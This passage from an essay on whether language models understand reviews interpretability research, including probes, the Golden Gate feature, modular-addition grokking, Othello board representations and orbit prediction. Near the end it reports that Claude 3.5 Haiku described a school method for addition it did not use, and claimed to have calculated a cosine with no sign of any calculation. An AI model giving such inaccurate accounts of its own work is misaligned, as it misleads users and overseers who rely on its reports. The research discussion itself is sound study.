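Still, the results count against giving the weaker models full credit for understanding. If a model solves a problem and then fails at a slightly different version, it probably solved the first with a narrower method than its answer suggested. Similar evidence showed that the horse Clever Hans was not doing arithmetic.

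The best models' mistakes may have little to do with understanding. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. A colour-blind person who understood the question might still give the wrong colours for the letters in the neon sign.

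## What the inner workings of trained networks show

Block's lookup table gives the same answers as someone who understands, but hardly anyone would call its method understanding. If the method matters, we have to examine it. This is in one respect much easier with an artificial network than with a brain, because researchers can record every number the network computes, change any of them and run it again. But working out what, if anything, the numbers represent is hard, because nobody chose them. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

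### Reading a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. If Bob ran the network by hand, the weights would be in his boxes and the activations would be the intermediate results on his scratch paper.

Researchers look for information in the activations with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict some fact from them. Suppose they want to know whether a layer's activations contain the information that a text is about a bridge. They run the network on many texts, some about bridges and some not, and record the activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and then adds a constant. Training adjusts the multipliers and the constant to make the total positive for texts about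 bridges and negative for the others. If the layer had only three activations, the probe might end up with the multipliers 2, −1 and 0 and the constant −1. A text with activations 3, 1 and 5 would then score 6 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 4, so the probe would predict that it is about a bridge. The researchers then test the probe on texts they didn't use to train it.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. It can also be hard to tell what a probe has detected. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a probe meant to detect politicians may instead detect people in general, unless its training examples include plenty of people who are not politicians.

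Researchers therefore also intervene by changing some activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its language models, that appeared when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern also appeared for descriptions in several languages and for pictures, and it was strongest for that bridge. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This test is crude, but it shows that the pattern influences what the model writes.

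Patterns like this are called features. They are hard to find because a single neuron is usually part of many features. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how reliable the main tool is for separating them.

### A network that learned to add

The most complete explanation of this kind is for a network that does one simple task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock face, with the count returning to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network received the numbers as 113 arbitrary labels, with no indication that 56 comes after 55, so it was in much the same position as Kaernbach's uninformed participants.

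There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and went through those questions 40,000 times. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other questions rose quickly to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

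Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing by the end. It treats addition as turning around a circle. For a frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the angle

2π*k* × *a* / 113

or, more exactly, by the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers with formulas that many people learn at school:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

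This gives the position on the circle after both turns. Turning 126 steps around a circle of 113 steps ends in the same place as turning 13, so the network doesn't have to subtract 113 from 126. Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer.

With a frequency of 1, the right answer would barely win. For 55 + 71, 13 would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998. The network gets around this by using five higher frequencies and adding up the scores. If all five count equally, the scores are:

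| Frequency | Score for 13 | Score for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

No wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, so 13 wins easily.

The evidence that the network uses trigonometry is unusually good. The weights that represent the numbers rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers go from 0 to 112, almost entirely at a handful of frequencies. The five frequencies in the table account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, the network answered as accurately as before. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores greatly increased the loss, a measure of error, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

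They could also follow the change from memorising to calculating. For roughly the first 1,400 rounds, the network didn't use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 it relied on them increasingly, so removing them hurt its performance on the training questions more and more. The memorised answers faded and its accuracy on new questions jumped only after that. The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Calculating needs smaller weights than memorising, so it gradually replaced it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never got beyond memorising.

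After 1,400 rounds of training, the network answered every training question correctly from memory. After 14,000, it still answered them all correctly, but by calculation, so those questions alone could not reveal the change. New questions would have revealed it eventually, but for thousands of rounds in between, the network was building its method of calculation while its answers to old and new questions hardly changed. During that time, only looking inside the network could show what was happening.

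Shieber's argument about the size of lookup tables does not apply here either. A complete table for this task has 12,769 entries, and the network has more than 200,000 weights, so it had ample room to store every answer.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on the same task can learn different methods when the training settings change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights. These findings make it risky to assume that a network calculates in a particular way just because another one does.

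In the functional sense, the network understands something, since it applies a general method to new questions. This understanding is very limited, because the network can't use its method to work out what time a train arrives and doesn't represent numbers as amounts of anything.

### The Othello board

Unlike a sum, a board game has a changing position for a network to keep track of. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square now.

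Beckmann and Queloz describe a series of studies that began in 2023, when Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves, even in games that followed an opening the researchers had kept out of the training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening, so memory alone could hardly explain the result.

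Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, but more complicated ones had an error rate as low as 1.7%. This was promising, but a complex enough probe might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the model's activations. The researchers got more persuasive evidence by altering the activations so that a disc appeared to have the other colour. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

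Later in 2023, Nanda and two colleagues removed most of the doubt about the probes. They used linear probes to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white, and the probes read the board almost perfectly. The model had represented the discs as "mine" and "yours", which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players.

In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar representations of the board in larger and more recent models. But in 2024, Lin and colleagues found that the original model also used many local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only if a player moves to A4 while particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Nanda and his colleagues had noticed that the model relied less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are left.

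### How a chatbot adds 36 and 59

Small networks trained on one task may be a poor guide to the models people talk to. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They built a copy in which about 30 million features replaced the model's neurons, and traced which features influenced which others as the copy processed a sentence. They then tested their conclusions by intervening in the original model.

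One sentence was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This would not have happened if the model had only memorised the answer from a similar sentence. The model also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so it was apparently reasoning and remembering at the same time.

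Another result bears on Searle's contrast between an English subsystem that knows about restaurants and a Chinese one that knows only squiggles. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in different languages, including English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. These led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. English was privileged in some ways, but there was no separate subsystem for manipulating Chinese symbols. If the model has any grasp of what "small" means in English, it is hard to deny that it has much the same grasp in Chinese, though a critic can still deny that it has any in either language.

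To add 36 and 59, the model uses two methods at once. One gives a rough total, near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the model's answer in this conversation, they found the same two methods as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to add by practising, and learned to *explain* addition from people's explanations.

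This shows that a model's account of its own workings can be fluent, plausible and wrong. It doesn't show that the model can't add, or that it fails to understand addition in the functional sense. People also follow rules they can't explain. English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", and most of them would struggle to explain why. Anthropic reports a worse case, in which the model generated a claim that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of any calculation. Asking Bob was a reasonable way to find out whether he knew Chinese, but a model's answers about itself are much weaker evidence.

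The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text with no plus sign. In one case, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the last digit of the year comes from adding 6 and 9, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is much better evidence of understanding than a correct sum, because the model used the same knowledge of addition for a quite different purpose.

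Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. The examples they published are the successes. According to Anthropic, understanding the results for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that existing methods partly explain processes that are simpler than the models' more impressive abilities. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. So researchers have shown that some answers come from sensible inner processes, but they still can't say what proportion do.

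### Predicting orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravity, which also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

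They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the facts, and 1 is perfect.) Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little more training on a new task, which was to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have found the new task easy. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five didn't mention distance at all. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). It would be a mistake to read much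 into the details, since a search of this kind produces nonsense when there is no simple law to find. But a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly did recover Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network could do with a little new training. They didn't use an ordinary probe to find what could be read from the network's activations, because activations may contain many kinds of information and a probe doesn't show which kind the network relies on.

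They applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks briefly on a few labelled games and looked at how the networks labelled other games. If a network relies on the board, it should label two games alike when they lead to the same board. A network of the type behind chatbots scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure after training on Othello, and one without that training scored 0.71. The trained network was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

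In another experiment, they trained a network that already knew Othello moves to reproduce the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had recovered as much of the board as it needed for choosing legal moves, and seemed to have little interest in the rest. (Plenty of students treat a syllabus this way.)

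These findings are consistent with the interventions, which showed that a network used something like a board to choose its moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that such a network may not be able to use the board for anything else. Both results matter to the functional sense of understanding, because someone who understands where the discs are can tell which moves are legal and also count the discs to see who is winning.

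In a 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attributed the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it had done so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates, added random error during training to make the networks more robust, and varied how many past positions each network received.

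| Past positions the network could see | How well probes recovered the shape of the ellipse (R²) | How well probes recovered the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A network with a long view of the past had become something like Kepler, and one with a short view something like Newton. This makes sense. If the network sees only two positions, a good estimate of the third is

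next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. It is hard to use two positions well without computing something equivalent to the force. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave better predictions over long periods.

The reply shows that networks of this kind can represent forces when doing so helps with the task. However, it relies on probes and doesn't show by intervention that the networks use what the probes found. The main lesson of the original study also still stands, since the networks that predicted best looked the least Newtonian. But a network could lack Newton's laws and still understand something, just as Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without them.

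### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz propose that we stop asking whether language models understand and ask which kinds of understanding their mechanisms support. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding consists in grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of understanding | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
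| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Different things, through facts that may change | The Othello board |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through one rule | Addition around a circle |

This adds a requirement about inner workings to the functional sense of understanding. It explains why Block's machine doesn't understand, since nothing connects the entries in its table. It also allows for degrees of understanding, since a model could have a good concept of a bridge without grasping the principles that keep one up.

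They discuss the objection that a pattern in the activations need not represent anything. A climate model contains jet streams in the sense that a suitable program could find them in its numbers, but no part of the model stands for a jet stream, and nobody thinks the model understands them. They reply that the Othello model is different because simple probes can read the board from its activations, and changing those activations changes its moves. The effect on the moves is the important part of this reply, because scientists could also read a jet stream from a climate model with a simple probe if they had chosen their variables conveniently.

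A pocket calculator is a more awkward case, because it applies one method to any numbers that fit on its display and so seems to have principled understanding of addition. Searle said that it understands exactly nothing. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that a network discovers its method, whereas engineers built in the calculator's method. But then understanding depends on history again, which raises the same problem about accidental copies. It seems better to accept that the calculator has a little of what they call principled understanding, and that such understanding is less impressive than it sounds.

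Other critics say that language models only combine rules of thumb or reuse templates from their training. Beckmann and Queloz largely accept this description but deny that it rules out understanding, since a good template can capture a real principle. Citing an earlier version of the ARC test, they also thought that language models were poor at finding new principles on the spot. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026 make that view hard to maintain.

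Beckmann and Queloz's main reservation is that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, good and bad, which work at once with little coordination. For example, researchers found a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, whatever the argument is about. But models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than a valid argument with sensible premises, because other mechanisms respond to the silly content. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice that they are relying on a shortcut and replace it with something more systematic.

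Memorising and reasoning can sometimes be separated in a language model. Merullo and others identified which of a model's weights mattered for only a few inputs and removed them. The model became much worse at reciting text from memory and at answering questions without a source to consult, but kept most of its ability to reason. This supports the view that memorising and reasoning are different processes in the same model, as they were in the network that learned to add. We therefore can't tell from a correct answer alone which process produced it.

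### Bob runs the network

These studies show only which numbers a network computes and what happens when someone changes them. Bob would compute the same numbers. He could actually run the adding network by hand, since one question would take him about a week at one operation a second. His scratch paper would contain sines and cosines at the five frequencies, and removing those frequencies would ruin his answers just as it ruined the network's. He wouldn't know that he was adding or that he was doing it on a circle.

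If Bob were running the Othello model by hand, someone with the right probes could do some multiplication with the numbers on his latest sheet and set out the current position on a real board. If she then replaced a few of the numbers to represent a different position, Bob's next result would be a move that was legal only in that position, though he would notice only that some numbers had changed.

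This weakens one use of the program X argument. Tisthammerw took Bob's ignorance to show that the program was only handling meaningless digits. But the digits on Bob's paper are organised around the board, and that organisation controls the moves even though Bob knows nothing about it. His ignorance is therefore not reliable evidence about what the program keeps track of. If understanding in the functional sense includes keeping track of things and using the results, an investigator can find some of it in the room by examining the paper.

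If Bob were instead running Block's lookup table for Othello, his moves could be just as good. But the investigator would find no numbers for the disc on E5, only a list of games, each with a reply beside it. Changing one reply would change what Bob did in only one situation. In the network, changing the representation of one disc changes the moves that follow to fit the altered position. Conversation couldn't reveal this kind of difference in Block's thought experiment. The difference shows that a program need not be a disguised list of answers.

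These findings don't answer Searle, whose argument was never limited to lists. He could accept them all and say that they describe more elaborate syntax. The investigator calls some numbers "the disc on E5" because she has compared them with a board, and Searle would say that she supplies the meaning. The interventions make this reply less convincing than it was for the symbols in the room, because the network uses the numbers in place of the disc when it chooses moves, whether or not anybody compares them with a board. Whether that use makes the numbers *about* the disc depends on which theory of meaning is right, and we can't settle that with probes.

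Someone who uses "understand" to imply awareness has even less reason to change their mind. Havlík reports that the computer scientist Anders Søgaard thinks people can understand language unconsciously, and therefore that language models can understand without being aware of it. If Søgaard is right, these findings are evidence of understanding but not of awareness.

Researchers also couldn't simply build a probe for awareness. To train a probe for bridges, they need texts that they know are about bridges and texts that they know are not. To train one for awareness, they would need cases in which they knew that a network was aware and cases in which they knew it wasn't. They can usually ask people what they are aware of, which is how we know about blindsight. With a language model, they would be relying on what it says about its own inner workings, which can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku said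 that it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, but it had used a different method.
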